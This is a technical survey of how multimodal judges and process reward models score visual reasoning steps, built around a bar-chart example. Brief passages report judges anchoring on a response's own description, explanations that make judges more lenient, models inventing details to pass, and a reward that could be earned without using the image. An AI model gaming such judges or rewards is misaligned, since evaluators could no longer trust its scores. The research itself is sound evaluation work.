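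The experiments use the method to build a chain. The model proposes three candidates for each next step, and the program picks the accepted candidate with the highest mean score. If none is accepted, it picks the best of the rejected ones. Answer accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, by 2.4 to 22.2 percentage points (the abstract gives a range of only 2.4% to 5.2%). The main results compare the method with the unaided model and three trained critics, but not with a plain average of the same scores, so they don't show how much the disagreement rule contributes. Answer accuracy also can't show whether the method rejects misreadings that cancel out and leave the answer correct.

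### What the scorers need in place of a gold chain

Removing the gold chain from the scoring stage leaves other requirements.

| Scorer | Needed beforehand | Needed while scoring | How the chain becomes steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRace | Right answers and gold chains for a few failed attempts | A capable judge | GPT-4 applies the criteria to the steps as written |
| MiCEval | A rubric | A judge that can read the image and tell the step types apart | One sentence per step |
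| VisualPRM | The right answer to every training question, and a model able to finish the solutions | The trained scorer and the image | At most 12 steps, merged evenly if there are more |
| Scorer of Honghao Chen and colleagues | Right answers, continuations and GPT-4o's ratings | The trained scorer | Special markers around each step |
| Verifier of Sinha and colleagues | Three prompts and chosen cutoffs | A model that can judge the image, the logic and the relevance | The model writes one step at a time |

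The last column can make a large difference to the scores. Suppose a model writes chain C as six sentences, adding that the first bar is for 2021, that the third is for 2023, and that the rise is 75 − 45. The chain still has the same two misreadings, but if the other four steps get full marks, its MiCEval score rises from 0.58 to 0.76.

Merging steps can hide an error when labels are based on continuations. If the two bars are read in separate steps, "sales in 2021 were 45" gets a negative label when all 16 continuations fail. If the program merges the two readings into one step, the continuations start from both 45 and 75, and nearly all reach 30. VisualPRM merges steps by position to save computation, so a misreading can end up in the same step as the error that cancels it.

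*ProcessThinker* (2026) controls the division into steps more closely. A larger model rewrites existing solutions as tagged steps, leaving out trivial and repeated ones, then filters out results with missing steps, changed meaning or conflicts with the answer. The model being trained learns to write in this format, so a program can score each step separately. This works for researchers who train the model themselves. For a rationale from someone else's model, a scorer has to either accept the sentences as they are or rewrite them, which risks correcting a mistake or introducing one.

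## Catching misread visual facts inside the steps

The only errors in chain C are its two bar heights, however a scorer divides the chain into steps. Nothing in the chain's text contradicts them, so a scorer needs the chart or a reliable record of what it shows to find the errors.

*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes a real solution with the same fault. The question shows a folded sheet of paper with three equal angles and asks how large each one is. The model's solution treats them as the angles of a triangle, divides 180° by three and gets 60°. The answer is right, but the angles lie next to each other around the fold and don't form a triangle. A text-only judge would have no basis for marking an error, because the angles of an equilateral triangle are 60° each. Human annotators marked the two steps about the triangle as wrong and the rest as correct, including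 the conclusion. By that standard, the last step of chain C is also correct, because sales did rise by 30. A scorer has to find the fault in the two steps that read the bars.

### Kinds of misreading

A model can mistake one object for another, or misread an object's appearance or position, a piece of text, or a number. The table gives an example of each for a bar chart.

| What the model misreads | Example | Category used by Junxin Wang and colleagues |
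|---|---|---|
| Entity | It takes the 2022 bar for the 2023 bar | Object misidentification |
| Attribute | It sees a blue bar as green and looks up the wrong product in the key | None of its own |
| Spatial relation | It places the top of the 2022 bar above that of the 2023 bar | Structural misunderstanding |
| Text | It reads the label "2021" as "2024" | Object misidentification, which includes wrong labels |
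| Number | It reads 45 where the bar stands at 40 | Value misreading |

*VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of scientific images such as plots and plasmid maps, adds two faults that don't fit the table. A model can overlook something relevant or report something that isn't in the image.

A rationale can misread a value in an image without ever stating that value. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) separates direct misreadings, where a model reports 40 for a value plotted at 50, from indirect ones, where only a later comparison or conclusion reveals the error. If a model wrongly claims that "Sales in 2022 exceeded 2021 by 20", the misreading is indirect because the model states neither year's value. A scorer that checks only plain descriptions of the image would skip this step.

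### How many wrong steps are misreadings

VisualProcessBench, published with VisualPRM, is a collection of solutions whose steps people have labelled right or wrong. To find out why the wrong steps were wrong, Junxin Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the image, the whole solution and the number of a wrong step, and told it to choose one cause: visual misinterpretation, a logical error, a calculation error, a knowledge error or incompleteness. Visual misinterpretation accounted for most of the wrong steps, and its most common forms were structural misunderstandings and misread values.

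These labels depend heavily on Gemini, since people reviewed and corrected only a subset. Gemini 2.5 Pro also has trouble with charts. In *ChartMuseum* (2025), 28% of its sampled mistakes were errors in identifying a value on an axis, although only 22% of sampled questions required that skill. A labeller that misreads a figure can't reliably tell whether another model misread it or reasoned badly.

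Even a careful reader can find it hard to tell a misread visual fact from a faulty inference. In one geometry problem, the question states that AD = BC, and the model's solution concludes that AB = AC. Junxin Wang and colleagues describe this as an unsupported visual premise, but the model seems to have read the given fact correctly and drawn an invalid conclusion from it.

Counting steps also gives extra weight to early misreadings. In another example, a model puts the sharp corner of a graph at x = −2 instead of x = 1, and that single misreading makes four consecutive steps wrong. If Gemini attributed all four to the misreading, visual errors would make up a larger share of wrong steps than of original mistakes. Weiyun Wang and colleagues, who built VisualProcessBench, found fewer errors in the first three steps than in later ones. This could be because mistakes carry forward, although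 they attribute it to the greater difficulty of problems that need many steps.

Studies that classify failures without going step by step also find that perception is the main problem. In VIALS, calculation errors account for 3.8 to 10.7% of failures, depending on the model, and misapplied scientific principles for 2.3 to 6.4%. The other five categories all concern reading the image, so they make up at least 83% of failures if each failure has one category. *MathOPEval* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 outputs in which 86% of errors were perceptual and only 2% were in the reasoning process. Fifty of those outputs had right answers, but 17 of the 50 apparently rested on wrong reasoning. Both benchmarks test demanding visual work, so misreadings are probably a smaller share of errors on questions with simple pictures.

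### Comparing the step with a checked description

A judge with a reference description only has to compare chain C's 45 with the 40 in the description, so it doesn't have to read the image well. Jiang and colleagues chose this approach for MME-CoT partly because many visual questions are too hard for the judge, and they consider it unreasonable for a model to grade another model's reasoning on a question it can't solve without help.

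A judge can't use the description to check facts it omits. If the description leaves out the 2022 bar, the judge can't tell the true step "sales in 2022 were 55" from the false step "sales in 2022 were 60". It will reject both if it requires support from the description and accept both if it only looks for contradictions.

MME-CoT's written definition seems to require support, while its instruction to GPT-4o mainly rules out contradictions. The descriptions are short, so the choice between these standards will often matter.

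A short description can fully cover a chart with three bars, but not a photograph of a street. Annotators can record what their own solution uses and still leave out a shop sign that another solver finds useful. A judge could use the description for the facts it covers, and would then need to read the image accurately only for the details the annotators left out.

### Marking the region that holds the evidence

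People can also mark where a fact appears instead of writing it down. For the 283 problems in *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces*, experts drew boxes around the parts of the image that each visual step relies on. The reference solutions average 3.3 visual steps and 5.0 boxes. For the bar chart, a useful box would contain the 2021 bar and the axis beside it, so a judge could enlarge that part and read the bar's height.

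The benchmark doesn't use its boxes this way. It expects models to draw images as part of their reasoning, and compares those images with the boxed regions:

1. An image encoder turns each boxed region into a vector, combining the boxes if a step has several.
2. A program slides a window across each image the model has drawn and encodes every patch.
3. The score for a reference step is the highest cosine similarity between its region and any patch.
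4. The average over all visual steps is the coverage. To discourage a model from drawing one generic image for everything, the program multiplies coverage by 1 − 0.2(1 − D), where D is the number of different drawn images that serve as best matches, divided by the number of visual steps.

Chains A, B and C consist only of text, so all three score 0 on visual steps. The rationales of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also score 0, although these models answered the most text-answer questions correctly (38.3% each). A model that copied the chart accurately and then wrote "sales in 2021 were 45" could get a high visual score, because this comparison ignores what the model wrote.

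A high similarity score isn't good evidence that a drawing is useful either. Janus-Pro, an open model that answered 0.4% of these questions correctly, scored 53.2 on visual steps. GPT-5.4 with an image generator answered 33.2% correctly and scored only 61.8.

Even with a better comparison, a box would show only where to look, and a person or program would still have to read the bar. The boxes also follow the reference solutions, so the 2022 bar in chain B would have no box unless the experts had also recorded chain B's method. They recorded a second solution for 72 of the 283 problems.

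### Letting the scorer read the image

MiCEval's judge and VisualPRM take the image itself as input. They don't rely on a description that could be incomplete, so chain B's use of the 2022 bar isn't a problem in principle, but the result depends on how accurately they read the image. In an example from Junxin Wang and colleagues, VisualPRM rewarded a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that wasn't in the figure.

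Weak perception can cause both kinds of error. A judge that reads the 2021 bar as 45 accepts the first step of chain C and rejects the first step of the gold chain. Missed errors should be more common when the judge resembles the model that wrote the chain. Reading "45" in the step may also make the judge more likely to read the bar as 45. The judge could also read the bar as 40 and still accept the step.

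TIM-PRM, another step scorer, reduces this bias by using tools to query the image independently of the step's claim. Junxin Wang and colleagues report that it uses tools on about one step in five. These calls add computation, especially when a researcher scores many long solutions.

Others train scorers specifically for perception. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) presents Perceval, which takes the image, question and response and writes out its verification. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the training annotations with the same prompt, so Perceval may miss the same errors they do. DiscPRM, from *Discriminative Visual Process Rewards for Scaling Thinking at Test-Time with Images*, also judges operations such as zooming in or marking an object, and checks whether the written step matches the visual evidence. Zooming in on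 the bar and its axis would make the misreading in chain C easier to see.

A low score from a direct judge can be hard to interpret. Ghasemlou points out that a reward for the final answer doesn't show whether the model misread the image or reasoned badly afterwards. A single score for each step has a similar problem, and a low score can also mean that the judge misread the image.

### Verifying the premises first

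Junxin Wang and colleagues try to separate these causes with explicit visual premise verification. Their method first estimates whether the visual facts behind a chain are reliable, then uses that estimate to limit the scores of the steps that depend on them:

1. The solving model attaches to each step the visual fact it relies on, such as "The table entry in row 2, column B is 12", or leaves the field empty. These claims form a checklist.
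2. A second model, the extractor, reads the image and the question once, without seeing the solution. It lists numbers, relations (such as two perpendicular lines) and structures (such as a cone on a cylinder), each with a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. A program gives each claim a support score p. A number has support if it differs from the extracted value by less than 15% of the claimed number, and p is then the extractor's confidence. If the difference is larger, or the list has no matching fact, p is 0. For relations and structures, p depends on how many words the claim shares with an extracted fact. A claim that the program can't classify gets 0.5.
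4. The reliability r of the whole chain is the geometric mean of the support scores, after the program adds 0.000001 to each so that a zero doesn't make r exactly 0.
5. A trained step scorer estimates the probability u that a step is correct. Its reward is R = 2u − 1, which runs from −1 to 1.
6. If the step relies on the image, the program multiplies R by a gate, α = 1/(1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5))). The gate is close to 1 when r is high and close to 0 when r is low. Other steps keep their full reward.
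7. To rank solutions, the program takes the geometric mean of (R + 1)/2 over all steps.

The table applies these formulas to the bar chart. It assumes that the step scorer misses every misreading and gives each step a probability of 0.9, so every chain would score 0.90 without the gate. The extractor reads 40 and 70 correctly with 0.95 confidence, and only the first two steps of each chain rely on the image.

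| Chain | Support for its two visual claims | Reliability r | Gate α | Chain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gold) | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B (valid), if the program looks for two differences of 15 | 0 and 0 | Almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| C (reads 45 and 75) | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| C with larger misreadings (50 and 80) | 0 and 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

Chain C keeps its full score because both errors fall within the tolerance (5 is 11% of 45 and 7% of 75). Any whole-number reading of the 2021 bar from 35 to 47 would pass. Some tolerance makes sense when both models estimate a height from an axis, but a scorer could require an exact match for printed numbers.

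Chain B is sound but scores lower than C because it claims differences between bars, while the extractor lists heights and the matching procedure doesn't subtract them. If the program classifies the claim as a relation ("2022 is greater than 2021"), it may find support. But it wouldn't check the amount, so a false increase of 20 would have the same support as the true one of 15.

The extractor may also omit the 2022 bar. It learned from a larger model that had the reference solution and listed the facts needed to solve each problem. The training problems came from geometry and table collections, so reading bar heights is outside its main training.

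The gate also weakens the penalty for faulty steps that the step scorer correctly identifies. Suppose the scorer gives each of the two misread steps in the last row a probability of 0.1. Without the gate, the chain would score 0.21. The gate moves the two negative rewards close to zero, and the score rises to 0.61. Junxin Wang and colleagues intend unreliable premises to make rewards neutral, because the scorer may itself have misread the image and would then penalize sound steps.

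One missing fact can affect every visual step, because r applies to the whole chain. Even if all other claims have full support, a single 0 keeps r below 0.5 unless the checklist has at least 20 claims. Junxin Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose separate reliability scores for each step.

The method also relies on the solving model to list its premises. In an audit of 1,780 steps, 1,305 needed visual information, and the models left the visual-fact field empty for 77 of these (5.9%). The rate was 10.6% for the smallest model and 1.2% for the largest. The audit checked only whether a model had listed at least one visual fact. For the step "sales rose from 40 in 2021 to 75 in 2023", a model could list only the correct reading of the 2021 bar and the step would still count as complete.

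### How much the premise check helps

Junxin Wang and colleagues tested the method with three sizes of InternVL2.5, an older open model. The models wrote eight solutions to each question, and the team kept the one with the highest score.

| Solving model | One solution | Best of eight by VisualPRM | Best of eight by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32.8% | 41.4% | 41.7% |
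| 26 billion parameters | 37.2% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| 38 billion parameters | 45.4% | 50.7% | 55.2% |

The new method clearly improves on taking a single solution, but its advantage over VisualPRM is small except with the largest model. Surprisingly, given that the new method is meant to catch misreadings, VisualPRM did better with the two smaller models on MathVerse-VO, which presents the whole problem as an image (35.8% against 29.5%, and 39.1% against 32.5%).

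The gate, which limits the scores of steps with doubtful premises, probably contributes little to the improvement in accuracy. Junxin Wang and colleagues also ranked solutions by the share of steps with a positive reward. The gate is always a positive number, so it can't change a reward's sign and therefore can't affect this share. Accuracy still rose by 8.2 to 8.9 percentage points, compared with 8.9 to 9.8 points under the usual ranking.

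For the same reason, the gate as defined in the published formulas can't change a verdict on VisualProcessBench, where a step counts as correct if its reward is above zero. Yet the reported score varies from 66.7 to 67.5 when the researchers change the gate's threshold, so their program must differ from the formulas. The extracted facts can also help as input to the judge. When the researchers attach their method to an outside judge, they include the facts in its prompt.

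### The same steps with and without a description

Their ablations, which change or remove parts of the system, are therefore a useful test of descriptions. In every row below, the judge sees the image and scores the same human-labelled steps. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for incorrect ones.

| What the judge has besides the image | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Extracted facts | 67.5 |
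| An ordinary caption | 63.4 |
| No description | 62.1 |
| A corrupted caption | 61.2 |
| Extracted facts, shuffled | 59.8 |
| Extracted facts, with many removed | 35.8 |

The list of facts raises the score by 5.4 points, while a caption raises it by only 1.3. Another variant, which apparently also removes the list and keeps the image, scores 64.1. Compared with that variant, the list would add 3.3 points. Removing the image instead of the list lowers the score by 12.5 points, so the list doesn't replace showing the judge the image.

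The judge does worse with shuffled facts than with none, and much worse with an incomplete list than with an empty one. It probably treats the incomplete list as complete and rejects true steps whose facts are missing. The published scores can't confirm this because they don't separate false rejections from missed errors.

Models wrote all these descriptions, and nobody corrected them before the judge used them. In a separate check of 534 images, people found that 82% of the extracted facts were right and that the lists included 92% of the facts needed for a solution. The check left out the other 66 images in the sample of 600 because their output was missing or invalid. Descriptions checked by people would probably help the judge more, provided they covered the facts the steps relied on.

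## Whether the judge needs to see the image

Suppose a judge receives only a question and the step "sales in 2021 were 40". The step is true of the bar chart used so far, but it would be false of a second chart with bars at 45 in 2021 and 75 in 2023. The judge would receive the same text for both charts, so it would have no basis for giving different verdicts. Yet switching from the first chart to the second makes chain A wrong and chain C right.

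The judge can still guess which reading is more likely. If round numbers are more common in charts, it will do slightly better than chance by choosing 40 over 45, but it will also reject correct readings that are unusual. It can reliably catch only misreadings that contradict the rest of the text, such as pie chart shares that add up to 110%.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, calculate how often a judge without the image would prefer the true version of a chain to the false one if both were equally plausible as text. If the judge gives both versions the same score in a share t of cases, it prefers the true one in (1 − t)/2 of them all, which is at most half. They also ran five open judges without images on four datasets. The rate at which the judges preferred the true version did not differ reliably from 50% in any of the 20 combinations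 of judge and dataset, although the highest was 64% and two of the datasets had only 16 and 22 questions.

A reference helps only with the facts it records. Gold chain A exposes the readings of 45 and 75 but doesn't cover the 2022 bar.

### Reasons to hide the image

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) hides the image from the judge. Its benchmark has 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. The judge, Claude Opus 5, receives the question, a reference answer written by a person, a list of criteria and the candidate's answer. Guo and colleagues write that this setup "keeps the judge from re-adjudicating perception".

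The benchmark's results support this choice. Claude Opus 5 answered only 30.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.1% for people. A judge with such weak perception would often be wrong if it relied on its own reading of the image over the reference.

Comparing two texts is much easier. When judges from three companies graded the same answers from five models, each pair of judges agreed on more than 95% of them, with a kappa of at least 0.92. This shows that the judges apply the criteria in nearly the same way, but not that the reference answers are right, because all three judges used the same ones.

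For MMRB, the benchmark with several images per question, Cheng and colleagues chose the text model Qwen3-32B mainly because it is much cheaper and faster than GPT-4o. A multimodal judge would also have to process all of a question's images for every chain. The judge doesn't receive the question either. The printed prompt contains only the annotated solution and the candidate chain, which are enough to find paraphrases of the reference steps.

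Guo and colleagues grade final answers, while Cheng and colleagues grade steps, but neither judge can check a visual claim that the reference doesn't cover. Guo and colleagues tell their judge to ignore extra correct detail, but without the image, the judge can recognize false detail only when the reference contradicts it.

In one control experiment, GPT-6 Astra, the best model on the benchmark, still passed 6.6% of the time without any image or video. These passes were mostly on questions with two possible answers, where the model picked one and invented details to support it. This adds only a little luck to a test of final answers, but the invented details are the errors a rationale scorer should find.

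### True statements the reference leaves out

A judge can instead treat anything missing from the reference as unsupported. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) shows how this leads to false rejections. They tested judges on pairs of whole answers about an image, where people had marked the better one. In one version of the test, the judge first answered the question and then compared both candidates with its own answer. In one example, it rejected a candidate for mentioning the position of a sign. The position was correct, but the judge had left the sign out of its own answer.

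The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of pairs, MLLM-as-a-Judge. It separates the pairs by whether people preferred the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation and detail, or the less informative one.

| What GPT-4o compares the answers with | Better answer is more informative | Better answer is less informative | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 85.3% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
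| Its own answer | 80.7% | 31.8% | 65.1% |
| A corrected merger of both answers | 90.1% | 45.3% | 75.8% |

Using its own answer made GPT-4o better at rejecting false details but worse at accepting true ones, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. With an image caption, the judge had the opposite problem and accepted unsupported details that it couldn't check against the caption.

The last row is BIRCH, a method in which the judge corrects both answers against the image and merges them into one text. This text should contain a true version of every detail that either answer mentions. For the bar chart, it would include the 2022 bar whenever a candidate used it, even if no annotator had thought of chain B. But the judge has to read the bar correctly to write the text, so BIRCH depends on the judge's perception, which Guo and colleagues chose not to rely on.

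Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *MR. Judge*, also found that written descriptions of images sometimes lack the details needed for a reliable decision. To produce training examples for a multimodal judge, they had a text-only model compare answers using a description of each image. They added a hint about which answer was right to make up for the missing details. A language model then removed mentions of the hint and changed "image description" to "image", so the finished examples read as though their writer had seen the image.

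### How much accuracy the image adds

Judges with access to the image may make little use of it. Zou and colleagues ran six judges with and without the image on VL-RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs that are difficult to judge, and found that the image raised accuracy by under 5 percentage points. Khanbayov and Kurban cite this finding.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench with image | Without image | Gain | Gain on MLLM-as-a-Judge |
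|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.1% | 57.9% | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 53.7% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 59.5% | 55.4% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.8% | 42.6% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 48.8% | 46.3% | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 56.0% | 54.1% | 1.9 | −0.1 |

Newer models have replaced most of these judges. The small gains also don't prove that the judges ignored the images, because each gain is the number of verdicts the images corrected minus the number they made wrong. If the images correct 12 verdicts out of 100 and make 9 others wrong, accuracy rises by only 3 points although 21 verdicts changed.

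How much the image helps also depends on the choice of pairs. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, the better answer is the more informative one in 68% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the more informative answer would score 68% without the image. That is higher than any of the six judges scored with it. The image made a larger difference on the pairs where the more informative answer was not the better one.

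Even so, Zou and colleagues found cases where a judge could read the image but didn't use what it read when judging. In one case, when asked for the name of a park, the model correctly answered that the image doesn't show it, but as a judge it preferred an answer with a made-up name.

These results also make it harder to interpret judges trained only on text. *FLEX-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a multimodal model on about 1,000 written judgments of text answers, then gave it images when it judged. Its accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs without ties rose from 42.5% to 65.5%. But other judges lost little on that benchmark when Zou and colleagues removed the image, so the improvement may come mostly from comparing texts better.

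Results for pairs of whole answers may not apply to individual steps. An answer can win because it has more detail or a clearer explanation, but in a step like "sales in 2021 were 45", a judge can assess little except whether the claim matches the image. The image should therefore matter more for judging steps that describe it than for comparing whole answers. The premise-verification experiments are consistent with this: removing the image clearly lowered the judge's score on human-labelled steps. But that score is a different measure from accuracy on pairs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

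### Editing the image while the text stays the same

Khanbayov and Kurban test more directly whether a verdict depends on what the image shows. They take a correct chain, make a copy with one false visual claim, and edit the image so that the claim becomes true. The judge scores the copy twice, once with the original image and once with the edited one. For the bar chart, the copy might claim that sales in 2021 were 45, and the edit would raise the 2021 bar from 40 to 45. A judge that reads the chart correctly should reject the copy with the original chart and accept it with the edited one.

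Grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image

Subtracting the second share removes changes unrelated to the claim. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always responds correctly scores 1.

A low grounding score is ambiguous. The judge may ignore the image, or it may read the original bar correctly as 40 and still read it as 40 after the edit, either because it missed the change or because its expectations outweighed what it saw. The verdict stays the same in all these cases, so the grounding score can't be higher than the share of cases in which the judge's reading changes. Khanbayov and Kurban call this ambiguity the perceptibility confound.

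Their second test uses only the original image and measures the detection rate, which is how often the judge scores the correct chain above the copy with the false claim. To succeed, the judge has to read the bar as 40, but it doesn't have to notice an edit. This test is closer to a scorer's real work, which is finding misreadings of unedited images.

The main theorem states that the two tests together reveal how much less accurately the judge reads the edited images:

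Accuracy on originals − accuracy on edited images = (detection rate − grounding score) − share of verdicts that change after re-encoding

The proof assumes that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of it matches the claim, that the true and false claims are equally plausible as text, and that the judge never misreads the original as the inserted value. Under these assumptions, the judge detects the false claim whenever it reads the original correctly, so the detection rate equals its accuracy on originals. Its verdict changes on the edited copy whenever it reads that copy correctly, so the share of verdicts that change equals its accuracy on edited images.

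Suppose a judge reads 80% of the originals and 50% of the edited images correctly, and changes 5% of its verdicts after re-encoding. Its detection rate is 0.80 and its grounding score is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. The formula gives a loss in accuracy of (0.80 − 0.45) − 0.05 = 0.30. Someone who knew only the grounding score would underestimate how well the judge reads ordinary images. The score can't overstate that ability unless editing makes a detail easier to read.

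Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets. The table gives each judge's average.

| Judge | Grounding score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
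| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.01 | 0.48 |

The detection rate was at least as high as the grounding score in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. It was higher in all 18 combinations from the two larger datasets, by 0.32 on average. In those 18, the median ratio of accuracy on edited images to accuracy on originals was 0.54.

In six combinations, the grounding score was below 0.20 but the detection rate was above 0.5. The detection rate indicates that the judge didn't ignore the image, although the low grounding score alone would suggest that it did. The clearest case is Llama 3.2 Vision on ScienceQA, which detected the false claim in all 22 questions but had a grounding score of 0.

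A detection rate above 0.5 is evidence that a judge uses the image, but not that it reads images well. If ties are rare, a judge that reads 30% of the images correctly and guesses on the rest would reach 0.65, about the average for five of the nine judges.

Natural errors may also be harder to detect. A judge that shares the solver's weaknesses may make the same misreading, which would violate the assumption that it never misreads the original value as the inserted one.

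The experiments do not settle why the judges miss the edits. If the edits are too small for judges to see, judges should respond more often to larger changes in a bar's height. Khanbayov and Kurban found no such trend for three of the four judges they tested this way, and a nearly flat one for the fourth.

Neither measure reliably predicts how often a judge chooses a wrong reading from several candidates. On ChartQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a visually wrong candidate 11% of the time, compared with 42% for VisualPRM-8B, although VisualPRM-8B has much higher averages in the table. All these tests concern whole chains with one inserted error, so they don't show whether a judge would identify which step contains the error.

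### Writing down what the image shows

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, make the judge describe the image before it scores two answers. They argue that models pay less attention to an image as they write more text, so a score at the end of a long evaluation may depend on it very little. Their judge, MJ1, works in five stages:

1. It describes the images in the question and both answers.
2. It lists the claims in each answer.
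3. It marks each claim 1 if it agrees with the description and 0 if it doesn't.
4. It assesses both answers by criteria for the task.
5. It gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prompt on the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, without any training, using 500 pairs from each of two parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2. Compared with open-ended reasoning, the five stages raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on multimodal reasoning. The reasoning task is closer to rationale scoring, but its gain is about nine pairs out of 500, which could easily be chance. The comparison also changes the whole prompt, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from writing observations first.

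In another test, Kumar and colleagues replaced the images with those from other questions or with a grey square, and measured how consistently the judge's preference reversed when the two answers swapped places. Consistency was highest with the real images, lower with the grey square, and lowest with the wrong images. They suggest that a model with no image invents observations that may happen to fit the answers, while a model with the wrong image describes a scene that conflicts with them. This is some evidence that the image's content affects the verdict.

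After training that rewarded correct and consistent verdicts, MJ1 reached 77.0% on the full benchmark, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle earn the consistency reward with coherent text that doesn't depend on the image.

For chain C, written observations would make a wrong verdict easier to trace. If MJ1 wrote that the 2021 bar stands at 45, a person could see why it had approved the false step. But unlike the extractor in premise verification, MJ1 receives the answers before it describes the image, so the answers could influence its description.

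## Systematic biases of multimodal judges

A judge can describe an image correctly and still base its verdict on the candidate's text. Random errors would partly cancel out over many chains, but a bias shifts verdicts in the same direction each time. Researchers have measured these biases on whole answers, captions or chains, not on single steps, so applying the results to step scorers is an inference.

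### False claims the judge could have caught

A judge that rewards an answer misdescribing the image may have misread the image too, or read it correctly and ignored what it read. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls both failures perceptual judgment bias and measures them separately.

Park and colleagues take a correct response and have a model change a visual detail in it, such as a colour, a count or a position, while keeping the logic intact. For the bar chart, an edited response might be "sales were 45 in 2021 and 70 in 2023, so the rise is 25". The judge makes an error if it scores the edited response at least as high as the correct one. They also ask the judge a direct question about the image. They attribute the error to misperception if the judge answers wrongly, and to response anchoring if it answers correctly,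 meaning that the judge relied on the response's description of the image instead of its own reading.

| Judge | Errors from misperception | Errors from response anchoring | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| FLEX-Judge | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge (FLEX-Judge after further training) | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

Anchoring accounts for more than half of each judge's errors. This share is approximate because a judge can answer the direct question correctly by luck or without noticing the detail that the edit changed.

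Park and colleagues also made a third version of each response that had faulty reasoning as well as the false detail. The untrained judges preferred the correct response to this version more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over 10% when only the visual detail was wrong. A judge that reliably rejects badly reasoned responses may therefore be reacting to the text without checking the image.

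In all these cases, the judge misses an error. A reference description that includes the altered detail would help a judge that misreads the image. It might help less with a judge that anchors on the response, because that judge can already produce the right fact when asked. Tests by Zou and colleagues also suggest that giving a judge its own answer for comparison doesn't reliably help.

Training helped more. Perception-Judge learned to rank the three versions from correct to doubly faulty, using about 3,000 sets. Its reward was 1 for the right order, 2/3 for swapping two neighbours, 1/3 for an order further off and 0 for the exact reverse. The training cut anchoring errors by almost half and misperception errors by more than a quarter. But the test pairs came from the same kind of editing as the training examples, so the judge may partly have learned to recognize edited text.

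A comparison on human-labelled answers suggests a smaller benefit from the edited details themselves. Before training, FLEX-Judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.404. Training on 10,000 ordinary pairs of better and worse answers raised the correlation to 0.454. Training on the same number of edited examples raised it to 0.458 when the judge compared them in pairs, and to 0.476 when it ranked all three versions.

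### Explanations that make a judge more lenient

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, keep the image, question and answer fixed and vary only the explanation. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to invent details, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. It also gave two kinds of ordinary explanation, a chain of thought produced with the answer and a plain justification written afterwards. Fourteen judges saw the image but no reference answer, and rated each answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct.

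The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, and the wrong answers it accepts are missed errors. The incorrect rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, which are false rejections. The table gives the averages.

| What comes with the answer | Correct rejection rate | Incorrect rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
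| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |

Explanations therefore led the judges to miss more errors but make fewer false rejections. These changes nearly offset each other, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3%. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would hide most of the effect. Deliberately persuasive explanations, which Cai and colleagues also used to test remedies, lowered the correct rejection rate by about as much as ordinary ones (12.5 points).

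We can use signal detection theory to tell whether the judges became more lenient or worse at recognizing wrong answers. It assumes that a judge gives every answer an internal score and accepts the answer if the score passes a threshold. Right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, but their scores overlap. If a judge becomes more lenient, its threshold drops and it accepts more answers of both kinds. If it becomes worse at recognizing wrong answers, the scores of right and wrong answers move closer together.

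The calculation uses z, which converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A share of 50% gives z = 0, and smaller shares give negative values.

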